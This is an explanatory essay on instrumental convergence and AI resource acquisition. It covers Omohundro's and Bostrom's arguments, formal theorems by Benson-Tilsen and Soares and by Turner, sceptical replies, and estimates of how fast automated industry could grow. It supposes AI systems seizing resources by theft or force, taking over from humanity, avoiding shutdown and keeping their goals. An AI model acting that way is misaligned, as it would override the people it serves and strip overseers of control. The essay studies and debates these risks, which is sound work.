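# Resource acquisition by AI systems and how fast they could expand physically

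## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to follow it

In the literature on AI risk, resource acquisition means that an AI system gathers money, computing power, energy, matter or space because these help it reach its goals. Many writers expect capable systems to do this whatever their goals are. A related question, studied mostly by economists and forecasters, is how fast factories, mines and robots could multiply once they no longer needed human workers. Combining the two gives a scenario in which an AI sets out to gather resources and has the physical means to do so very quickly.

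The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew that picture early. As Omohundro wrote in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), a drive to acquire resources leads to competitive behaviour and "promotes rapid physical expansion and imperialism". His sentence contains three claims:

1. Capable AI systems will tend to acquire resources.
2. Doing so will bring them into competition with people, firms and states, or with one another.
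3. Physical production could expand very fast.

Each of the three claims needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about the long chains of events that, in some accounts, lead from an AI failure to human extinction, where support for one step does not automatically carry over to the rest.

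### How the claims come apart

Physical expansion could be fast even if the AI has no drive to acquire resources. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence or other new technology. Investors would then fund robots and automated factories because they are profitable. If one American state banned them, construction would move to a neighbouring state. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives further human motives: cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and rival countries would compete for the weapons it made possible. A perfectly obedient AI would serve these purposes as well as one that wanted resources for itself, and probably better.

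The reverse case is an AI that seeks resources in a world where physical expansion is slow. It might accumulate money and lease every server it could find, while new power stations still took years to build. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for this case in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), one of the founding papers on the drive to acquire resources. In his account, agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that expansion is not worth the effort.

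Acquisition need not mean conflict either. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro lists trade among the ways in which a system might get what others own, along with manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Some resources also have no current user. Humanity consumes energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface, according to the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. A system that bought its chips and put its solar panels in an empty desert would be acquisitive and, for a while at least, nobody's rival. (Plenty of sunlight does not mean plenty of everything. This year's output of advanced chips is finite, and whoever takes more of it leaves less for others.)

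Competition can also arise when the machines have no drives of their own. Two hostile governments, each with obedient robots, could race to build arms factories. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a side with a two-year head start has four times the output of its rival.

### Goals, utility and drives

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. Someone who saves money to pay for an operation has health as the final goal, or something close to it, and money as an instrumental one. Convergent instrumental goals are those that would help with a wide range of final goals. Money is a human example, since it helps people with very different final goals. Bostrom deliberately chooses odd final goals for his AI examples, such as calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips, because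 the thesis concerns the instrumental goals that agents would share even if their final goals were unrelated.

Much of the theory assumes that agents choose by expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest sum. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. The robot can keep its present hardware and win 60 games for certain, or it can search for a faster computer, with an even chance of ending up with 200 wins or with 20. Searching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so the robot searches, even though nobody gave it the goal of owning better hardware. Because its utility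 function counts only games won, harm to other people has no weight in the sum unless a designer put it there.

Real AI systems may not choose like this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes that many arguments in the field assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which is not obvious.

The word "drive" comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A resource drive is a tendency to acquire money, computing power, energy, matter or space unless something counteracts it. Omohundro had explained the exception that autumn in a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). An agent whose top-level goals conflict with a drive does not have to follow it, but holding back has an economic cost, so the agent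 will follow the drive unless it gains something by holding back.

This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it allows for AIs that don't hoard resources. It is also harder to test. A single AI that leaves spare computers alone doesn't refute it, since training, instructions or a spending limit may have counteracted the tendency. A fair test has to measure both what the system does without those restraints and how reliably they work.

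Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Few people would say that a typical adult has a "drive" to file tax returns, though filing them helps with most of the things adults want. Similarly, the claim about an AI concerns what it would plan to do, and does not require it to crave anything.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A stock that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. If it starts at N₀ and grows at a continuous rate g per year, then after t years it stands at

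N(t) = N₀ × e^(gt).

It has doubled when e^(gt) equals 2, which happens when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Hence the one conversion needed throughout:

doubling time = 0.69 / growth rate.

A continuous growth rate of 0.69 a year doubles a stock in one year, a rise of 100%. At 0.03 a year, roughly the rate of a healthy modern economy, doubling takes 23 years. When growth is fast, the continuous rate is lower than the annual percentage increase because new machines start adding to output before the year ends.

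| Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 1.35 times the start |
| 0.35 | 2 years | about 33 times |
| 0.69 | 1 year | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 8 months | about 22,000 times |
| 2 | 4 months | about 485 million times |

The published estimates for automated economies use both growth rates and doubling times. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* equates growth of 0.8 a year with a doubling time of ten months, and *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives a range of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

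The last column of the table shows why a short doubling time should not be read as a forecast for a whole decade. If energy use rose in step with production, a five-thousandfold margin of sunlight would be gone after a little more than twelve doublings. That would take about 280 years at a growth rate of 0.03 a year, and about twelve years at 0.69. The claims about speed and competition are separate, but speed affects how long an acquisitive system could keep expanding without taking what someone else already uses.

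### Why it matters whether an economy can build its workers

In today's economy machines and workers need each other. A second excavator adds little if there is nobody to drive it. Because savings can buy more excavators but can't create more drivers, the supply of labour limits output. Rich countries have got round this mainly through technology that makes each worker more productive, and Trammell and Korinek put that improvement at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. The shortage of labour also limits reinvestment. By Binder's account, people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital, since there would be no one to staff many more factories.

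Now let machines do everything that workers do. In the simplest version that Trammell and Korinek consider, output becomes

Y = AK + BL,

where K is the stock of machines, L the fixed number of workers, and B the output of one worker. A is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of what the machines make, and a fraction d of them wears out each year, the machine stock grows at the rate sA − d. The workforce has dropped out of the formula. Take a machine that can build one copy of itself a year, with a tenth of all machines wearing out annually (round figures, for illustration only). With everything reinvested the stock grows at 0.9 a year and doubles in about nine months. With half reinvested it grows at 0.4 and doubles in about 21 months. No new invention is necessary for either, and the growth does not fade as the stock gets larger.

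If inventions raise A, growth speeds up, so the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second. But the formula leaves out land, ore and the time it takes to build a factory. Much of the disagreement about speed is over how much those omissions matter.

Self-replicating machinery, or "machines that build machines", means a set of factories, robots and mines that together can build another such set without human labour. Forethought thinks individual robots are unlikely to copy themselves, but a large set of factories could, with some plants making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Forethought calls the very fast growth of physical production that would follow from such machinery an industrial explosion. An economy's von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician who showed how to compute it, is the fastest steady rate at which the economy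 can grow if it reinvests all its output.

### A short history

John von Neumann also laid the foundations of expected-utility theory with Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. By 1948, according to the book chapter *From Idea to Reality*, he had worked out in the abstract how a machine could reproduce itself. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe the design's four parts: a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint specifies, a copier that duplicates the blueprint, a controller that runs the two in turn, and the blueprint itself. If another product is added to the blueprint, the machine makes that too, so it can serve as a general factory. Omohundro connected the goals of AI systems with physical expansion in his papers and talks of 2007 and 2008. Bostrom gave the argument about goals its best-known form in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis.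 Detailed estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow followed in 2025 and 2026, most of them from people who assumed the AI would exist and studied only the factories.

### The positions and the open questions

Omohundro and Bostrom hold that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to acquire resources. Thorstad, a sceptic, replies that the usefulness of resources does not show that agents will pursue them, let alone to a catastrophic degree. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concluded from the sceptics' work that nobody had yet satisfactorily formalized the general claim about power.

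Opinions on speed vary more widely. Binder uses input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, to calculate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. Forethought starts from a similar figure but thinks better technology could eventually cut the doubling time to weeks or days. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Those who expect slow growth point to bottlenecks, such as tasks that are hard to automate. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that spacecraft could carry the expansion to other stars by building copies of themselves from material they find on arrival.

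Three disputes run across these positions. The first, which experiments can address, is whether today's AI agents already take more money, computing power or access than their tasks require. The second is whether competition would push AI systems and states to expand even if none of them would otherwise have chosen to. The third is whether an AI that did expand would leave people the land, energy and materials they need to live.

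## The view that almost any goal gives an AI reason to acquire resources

Omohundro and Bostrom argue for a resource drive by starting from an arbitrary final goal and asking what would help achieve it. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts this reasoning into a mathematical model simple enough that a reader can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

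### Omohundro's chess robot

The standard example is again the chess robot. Omohundro explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that he chose chess because it is simple and seems harmless, and that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal. The argument has three steps.

Most goals need resources. Even a chess-playing robot can't pick a move without a processor and electricity. In 2007 Omohundro reduced the basic resources to space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work), because every computation and every piece of physical work uses them. The argument therefore applies even to AIs with hardly any plans in common, such as a chess robot and an AI that seeks world peace, since both run on electricity.

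The second step is that more resources usually allow better outcomes. Extra computing power would let the robot examine more moves, and money would buy it chess books and lessons. Omohundro describes rational systems of this kind as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". But a robot that only had to beat one beginner, once, would gain almost nothing from a second processor.

Finally, resources are worth more the earlier they arrive, because the robot can use them for longer. A server that plays 100 games a day will play 36,500 in a year if the robot gets it on 1 January, but only about half that if it gets it in July. The early start matters even more if the server can also earn money towards another server. Omohundro adds that there is a first-mover advantage, since whoever takes a resource first can keep others from using it. This gives the robot a reason to look for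 unclaimed resources. Most of those are in space, so Omohundro concludes that even a robot designed to play chess would have reason to build a spaceship.

Omohundro expects the robot to break into computers and rob banks because its utility function gives no weight to harm. Whether theft is the better plan depends on the odds of success and the consequences of getting caught.

How much the robot acquires also depends on prices. Besides the acquisition drive, Omohundro describes an efficiency drive, the tendency to get more out of what one already has. His resource balance principle connects the two. It holds that a system should shift resources among its parts until a little more would do equal good in each. The robot should therefore spend on better algorithms until the last dollar spent there adds as many wins as the last dollar spent on hardware. If it can improve its algorithms cheaply,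 it might buy no hardware for some time.

All of this assumes that the robot chooses by expected utility. Omohundro argues for that separately, using what he calls vulnerabilities, which are ways an agent can use up resources for no benefit by its own standards. Suppose someone prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. That person could drive round the bay forever, wasting fuel. By a theorem from von Neumann and others, an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximised expected utility. Evolution removes only the faults that have actually harmed animals, so others remain. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A system able to rewrite itself could find and repair such faults before they did any harm.

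Bostrom is more cautious on this point. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them takes effort. So the pressure towards perfect expected-utility reasoning may be weak in practice, even for a system that could achieve it.

Omohundro also accepts that some goals, such as turning itself off, give an AI no reason to acquire resources. He calls such goals "perverse" and thinks they have little bearing on most real systems. Goals with built-in limits on resource use are a more practical exception. Omohundro offers them as one way to counteract the drive to acquire resources, though he expects systems with these goals to remain under pressure to acquire more wherever they can.

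### Bostrom's version and its conditions

Bostrom begins with the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. If that is right, we can infer little about an AI's final goals from knowing that it is very intelligent, but we may still be able to infer what it would find useful in pursuing them. He therefore proposes the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that certain instrumental goals raise the chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

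Bostrom argues that the thesis applies to resources even for an AI without human social motives. People accumulate far more than they need, but much of that is for status, mates and influence. One objection is therefore that an AI without these motives might stop once it had enough computers to run its own mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. Bostrom rejects this objection because of what an AI could do with more resources and how much effort it would take to acquire them.

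Very advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. An AI could run faster or for longer, keep backups of itself, build defences, or create new lives and civilisations, and these projects could easily consume more than one planet. The technology would also make resources easier to acquire. If spacecraft could copy themselves, one successful launch would be enough to reach many star systems, so expansion would be worthwhile even if each extra system added very little. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cares only about its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for that planet, or to guard it.

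His most extreme case is an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but an expected-utility maximiser with no better option would keep checking.

As Bostrom says, the example holds only if checking uses up nothing the AI values. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance of an undetected fault starts at 1%, and each check removes 99% of the remaining risk. The first check is then worth 0.0099, the second 0.000099 and the third 0.00000099. If each check uses resources worth one-millionth of the value of success, the AI stops after two. The same loss would hardly slow an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. An AI with a modest goal is therefore much easier to contain than one with an open-ended goal, even though both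 have some reason to acquire more resources.

The agent's situation matters at least as much. Bostrom draws his strongest conclusion, unlimited acquisition, about what he calls a singleton, which here means a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals and can decide global policy alone. He expects much less acquisition from agents that cannot expand easily or that have rivals of similar strength. A latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An AI that merely suspects other superintelligences exist would face strategic questions that, in his view, nobody fully understands, and the answers could seriously qualify the thesis.

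An AI that discounts the future can still have reason to keep expanding. A resource obtained in 100 million years may count for almost nothing today, but Bostrom points out that the resources spent on sending a probe at that date are discounted by the same factor. An expansion that was worth starting therefore doesn't become pointless later. A steep discount rate could still stop the AI from starting, because it would have to spend resources before gaining any.

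### The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model

Omohundro and Bostrom made their arguments informally, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted a model in which they could prove that an agent would take resources from a place it cared nothing about. They divide the universe into a finite number of regions, each of which is in some state at every time step. A desert, for example, might be empty or covered in solar panels. The agent holds a pool of resources and decides how much to send to each region, without sending the same unit to two places. Whatever it doesn't send stays in the pool.

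The resources sent to a region determine what the agent can do there. Its action and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources that come back. Resources here include technology as well as energy and ore, since some actions require owning the right machine. A distant planet can be modeled as a region where nothing the agent does has any effect until it has obtained and spent a rocket.

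When the plan ends, the agent scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ),

where sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the score the agent gives it. It then follows whichever feasible plan has the highest total. An agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same number whatever state the region is in. Anything it does there can only be a means to something elsewhere.

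"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every step gives back at least the resources that went in and at least one step brings in something new. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Read strictly, the definition requires that return within the same time step, so a step must be long enough for a panel to generate the energy used to make it. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

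Their lemma concerns an agent that takes nothing new from a region it is indifferent to. If a compatible cheap lunch exists there, the agent can add it without lowering its total score. The lunch borrows only idle resources and returns them at every step, so the agent's other projects still have what they need on time, and the other regions end up exactly as they would have without it. The region with the lunch may look very different, but the agent gives every state of that region the same score.

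It follows that if the agent's best plan leaves room for a cheap lunch, there is an equally good plan that includes one. This is a weak result, because the agent's indifference to the region doesn't by itself give it a reason to touch the region or to leave it alone.

The main theorem also requires that the agent have a use for the resources it takes. Let u be the highest total score the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from region i. Suppose some plan for those other regions would score more than u, and a compatible cheap lunch in region i would supply the extra resources that plan needs. Then every optimal plan takes resources from region i.

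The proof compares the plan that includes the lunch with plans that take nothing from region i. Let c be the constant score the agent gives region i. The plan that includes the lunch scores more than u + c, and a plan that takes nothing from region i scores at most u + c, so it cannot be the best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the mathematics is easy and that readers who already found Omohundro convincing will think it trivial.

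The paper proves that an optimal plan includes at least one action that brings in new resources from the region. This is narrower than the claim in its introduction that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". For the broader claim to follow, the agent must still have a use for the next unit after each one it takes.

The paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, meets that condition. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region that reads 000 and is indifferent to one that reads 101. If it leaves the second region alone, it can at best burn one of its own 0s to flip another, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits in the second region, it can flip all three of its own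 and score 3. In general, when the other regions start with at least as many 0s as there are bits in the region the agent is indifferent to, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one. With only one 0 to flip, though, burning one bit would be enough, and the agent would have no reason to destroy the others.

### A worked example with solar panels

Suppose an AI wants to calculate digits of pi and will run one long calculation at the end of the year. It has 10 units of energy, each enough to calculate a million digits. Six are stored in batteries that it can't use until then, but the other 4 are idle and available now. If it spends those 4 on solar panels in a nearby desert that it cares nothing about, the panels will return 9 units before the calculation begins. It will then have 10 − 4 + 9 = 15 units and can calculate 15 million digits instead of 10 million.

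All the conditions of the theorem hold. The panels use only idle energy, they return more than they use up, and the AI can turn the surplus into digits. Every optimal plan therefore includes panels in the desert. The table shows what happens when one condition changes, with scores in millions of digits or the equivalent.

| Change to the example | Score if it leaves the desert alone | Score if it builds the panels | Better plan |
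|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | Build |
| It values an untouched desert at 3 | 13 | 15 | Build |
| It values an untouched desert at 7 | 17 | 15 | Leave alone |
| The panels return only 3 units | 10 | 9 | Leave alone |
| The panels return exactly 4 units | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Its computers can use only 10 units | 10 | 10 | Tie |

The second and third rows illustrate an extension of the theorem to agents that care a little about a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the conclusion still holds as long as the agent gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose by changing the region. Here the gain is 5, so an AI that values the untouched desert at 3 still has reason to build on it. The AI's designer would need to know roughly how profitable the desert could become, because a safeguard strong enough for this year's panels might fail with better ones. If the AI valued the untouched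 desert at 7, panels that returned 12 units would again give it reason to build, since it would then end with 18.

If the panels return only 3 units, the project loses energy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, states the general condition in the summary in its announcement *New paper*. The resources gained must be worth more than those used to extract them. Some resources meet this condition easily, since people already run mines and power stations at a profit. Whether others do depends on the technology available.

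If the computers can't use more than 10 units, building the panels and not building them are equally good for the agent, and the model doesn't determine which it would choose. Bostrom's paperclip argument suggests that a real system would usually find some slight use for the surplus, such as checking the digits. But even a slight disadvantage to building the panels would lead the agent not to build them.

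### The assumptions behind the theorem

A sum of separate scores for each region cannot represent many ordinary goals, such as limiting the total number of panels or sharing energy fairly between regions. With a limit on the total, whether one more panel matters depends on how many panels the other regions have. A penalty for each panel would fit, because it can be included in the score of the region where the panel stands.

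The agent also cares only about the final state. Two plans that end in the same state get the same score, even if one buys the desert and the other steals it. The model can represent an AI that objects to theft itself only if the theft leaves a trace in the final state. Scoring only the final state also drops most of Omohundro's third step, because the agent gains nothing from having resources early unless they help it produce more before the end.

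The third assumption is that nobody else acts. Each region changes only in response to its own state and to what the agent does there, and no region can take away resources that the agent keeps elsewhere. In the example, the owner of the desert can't retaliate by cutting off power to the AI's computers. The most the agent can lose by trying to take a region is whatever it sent there. In reality, someone who seizes land may face lawsuits, sanctions or a war, and could easily lose more than a few panels are worth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can include other agents only by supposing that their agent can predict how the others will respond. They still infer from the model that the agent would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force, and that it would not spare the places where people live unless it cared about them.

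In the model, holding extra resources also has no downside. An agent that might have to guard a stockpile or explain it to a regulator would have a reason to keep it small.

Finally, the agent in the model finds the best of all possible plans. No real system can do that, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their model can't be used to predict when a limited agent would begin to act this way. They still think a powerful system that only approximates expected-utility maximisation would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how. The theorem therefore gives good support to the claim that an agent will exploit a region when doing so helps it achieve its goals, if it is capable enough, indifferent to the region and unopposed. The sceptics focus on whether anyone will build such an agent, which the theorem doesn't address.

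### Turner and colleagues on keeping options open

Writers often cite a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) for the same conclusion, although the theorem is about options rather than resources. The paper defines an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there on average, over many possible reward functions (a reward function gives each state of the world a number, as a utility function does). Suppose a left path leads to one permanent end state and a right path leads to a junction with three. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four end states, and in 18 of them the highest reward is on the right. The theorem generalises this to cases where the end states on one side include a copy of those on the other, plus some more. Most ways of shuffling the rewards then make it optimal to head for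 the larger set, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of end states open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

An agent can keep its options open without acquiring anything, as the Pac-Man player does by dodging a ghost. Acquiring resources can also close options off. For example, a company that puts all its cash into a steel mill may own more in ten years, but until then it can do little except make steel. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents which give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present would tend to accumulate resources, at the expense of others. Their theorem counts how many goals favour one path over another, and it doesn't depend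 on finding a region that the agent doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead fix a single goal and ask whether seizing resources would serve it.

Even the tendency to keep options open has exceptions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with random rewards in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The first move is optimal only one time in three, because the extra options lie on a detour that most goals don't require.

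Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Turner and colleagues added a warning to their paper that optimal behaviour may differ in kind from what real systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) then extended the result to many decision procedures that are far from optimal, as long as changing their goal can redirect them towards different outcomes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the regions and the running rewards and allows any ranking of final outcomes. Power is still a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but in many situations one cannot tell which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goal. The prediction is most informative for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, much like the singleton for which Bostrom drew his strongest conclusion.

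## The view that a strong resource drive has not been shown

Sceptics about the resource drive accept that money, energy and computers are useful, but object that writers on AI risk move too quickly from "resources would help this agent" to "this agent will take them", and from there to "it will take so many that people lose control of their future".

### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

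1. Goal realization: some things, such as power and resources, would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals.
2. Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Thorstad uses himself as an example. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So the first claim is true of him. The second is true in a mild form, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. The third is false, partly from fear of failure but also because, he says, most people find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

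Many writers argue that misaligned AIs would lack these scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it threatens nobody. The third claim requires much worse misalignment, and he describes two forms it could take. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives some kinds of human disempowerment far less weight than it should. In "rapid swamping", the AI values another goal so strongly that an achievable amount of success at it outweighs the harm to people.

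Suppose an AI gains b from each paperclip, could make n of them by taking over, and assigns a loss of D to the takeover itself. It prefers to take over if b × n is greater than D, which can happen because D is too small (underweighting) or because b × n is too large (swamping). An AI that considered human disempowerment as bad as losing a billion paperclips would still prefer to take over if doing so let it make more than a billion, which at a gram each would take only a thousand tonnes of steel. As with the AI that valued an untouched desert, a safeguard of fixed size fails once the gains are large enough.

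Thorstad doubts that training will produce either fault to the necessary degree. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks this is plausible only if the AI receives its goal as a bare instruction and has a primitive understanding of what people mean. When he put the tumour plan to GPT-4o, an older language model, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. He accepts that trained agents sometimes learn the wrong goal, as when an agent in a simple game learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. But he finds no example that comes close to the third claim, and many of the examples involve very simple systems.

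GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, because a model can state a moral objection without acting on it. The point about simple systems is stronger, but developers can't train a system on a real opportunity to take over the world, so they have to hope that what it learned in other situations carries over.

Thorstad also argues that the theorem by Turner and colleagues about keeping options open doesn't establish the third claim. At most it suggests that agents would avoid shutdown, and it is conjecture that they would also seize resources. He then imagines that designers add a place called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains enough different states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents safe, or a sensible agent would recognise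 that one sheep-counting state is much like another. In the second case, the number of states is also a poor guide to whether the agent would accept shutdown.

Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling of rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best choice. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so this doesn't mean he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. Training, even if it is imperfect, doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

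These arguments show a gap in the case for catastrophe, and Thorstad claims no more than that. His third claim also sets a higher standard than concern about catastrophe requires. If one sufficiently capable system pursued power without limit, it would matter little that most others did not.

### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires might be like a random draw, and calculates what would follow. He too distinguishes between benefiting from having something and being likely to pursue it. For example, being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

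Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia. He lists every way the world could turn out and gives each a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers have the same average for every world and are as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount. They are also independent, so how much Sia likes one world is no guide to how much it likes another. Sia then maximises expected utility. Gallow calls an act convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts, so even a slight bias toward an act is enough.

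In a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. With three or more options, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three biases in these choices.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average of many random numbers, so it usually lands near the middle. An act with one certain result can score very high or very low, so it is more often the best or the worst available. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its results. This is 1 for a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely results. The effect can be modest. In his illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing them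 are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose that with new desires it would certainly choose prize *a*, while with its old ones it could still choose either *a* or *b*. Two of the three possible worlds are then ones in which it keeps its desires. If the values Sia places on the three worlds all come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

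The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days. The first one offered is its favourite one time in five, so it waits four times in five.

Resource acquisition is not among the biases Gallow identifies, and he denies that we should consider it more likely than not. He sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. New technology may leave more to chance, since its results are hard to predict. A bias towards more choices also doesn't always favour safety or strength. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again each time it survives. Other things equal, it is more likely to play at the start, because most of the possible plans involve playing.

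Jeremy Gillen objected, in the exchange collected in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, that none of the models contains an action resembling resource acquisition. People acquire resources to do better at later steps, and a single decision has no later steps. Gallow answered that his proofs covered every decision, including those with many stages. Gillen replied that the even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas the thesis is about how plans begin. Suppose ten complete plans are equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with buying a machine. Sia then buys the machine nine times in ten, even though any two plans are evenly matched.

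Gillen is right about this, and Gallow's own prize example works the same way. Whether acquiring resources leads to more or better plans remains an open question. Gallow said he had no idea whether that advantage would outweigh the bias against unpredictable plans in the case Gillen described.

The independence assumption also matters. Suppose an AI in a room at 20 degrees can bring it to 19 or 21 with its present equipment, and could bring it to 10 or 30 with a bigger machine. If its liking for each temperature is an independent random number, the bigger machine offers the best result only half the time. But an AI that wants the room as hot or as cold as possible always gets the machine, and one that wants exactly 21 degrees never does. Real goals usually have some pattern like this, with similar outcomes getting similar scores, and the pattern can make acquisition much more likely than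 in Gallow's model or rule it out.

### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis than Gallow does. Like Gallow, he assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, but he compares positions by what the agent could bring about from each.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent can now give whichever one it likes best a probability of 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. More computing power would raise this to 80%, leaving 10% for each of the others. The agent could then make any of the three outcomes more likely than it can now, so the extra computing power is better for any agent that isn't indifferent between them all. Tarsney proves this in general for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent would also take some risk to get the computing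 power. If it values its favourite outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it would accept any risk below 25% that the attempt leaves it with nothing, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might improve an agent's position in this way, but he adds that assuming they help with every possible goal takes "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some options and close others, so there may be no ranking of the resulting positions that holds for all goals.

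His proof of this has an agent choose between two positions that give it different kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility for two agents that score every outcome as either 0 or 1.

| The agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
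|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good, one is bad | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is good, nine are bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome wants a better chance of getting it. We can't say which position an agent would seek without knowing which kind it is. Tarsney shows that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

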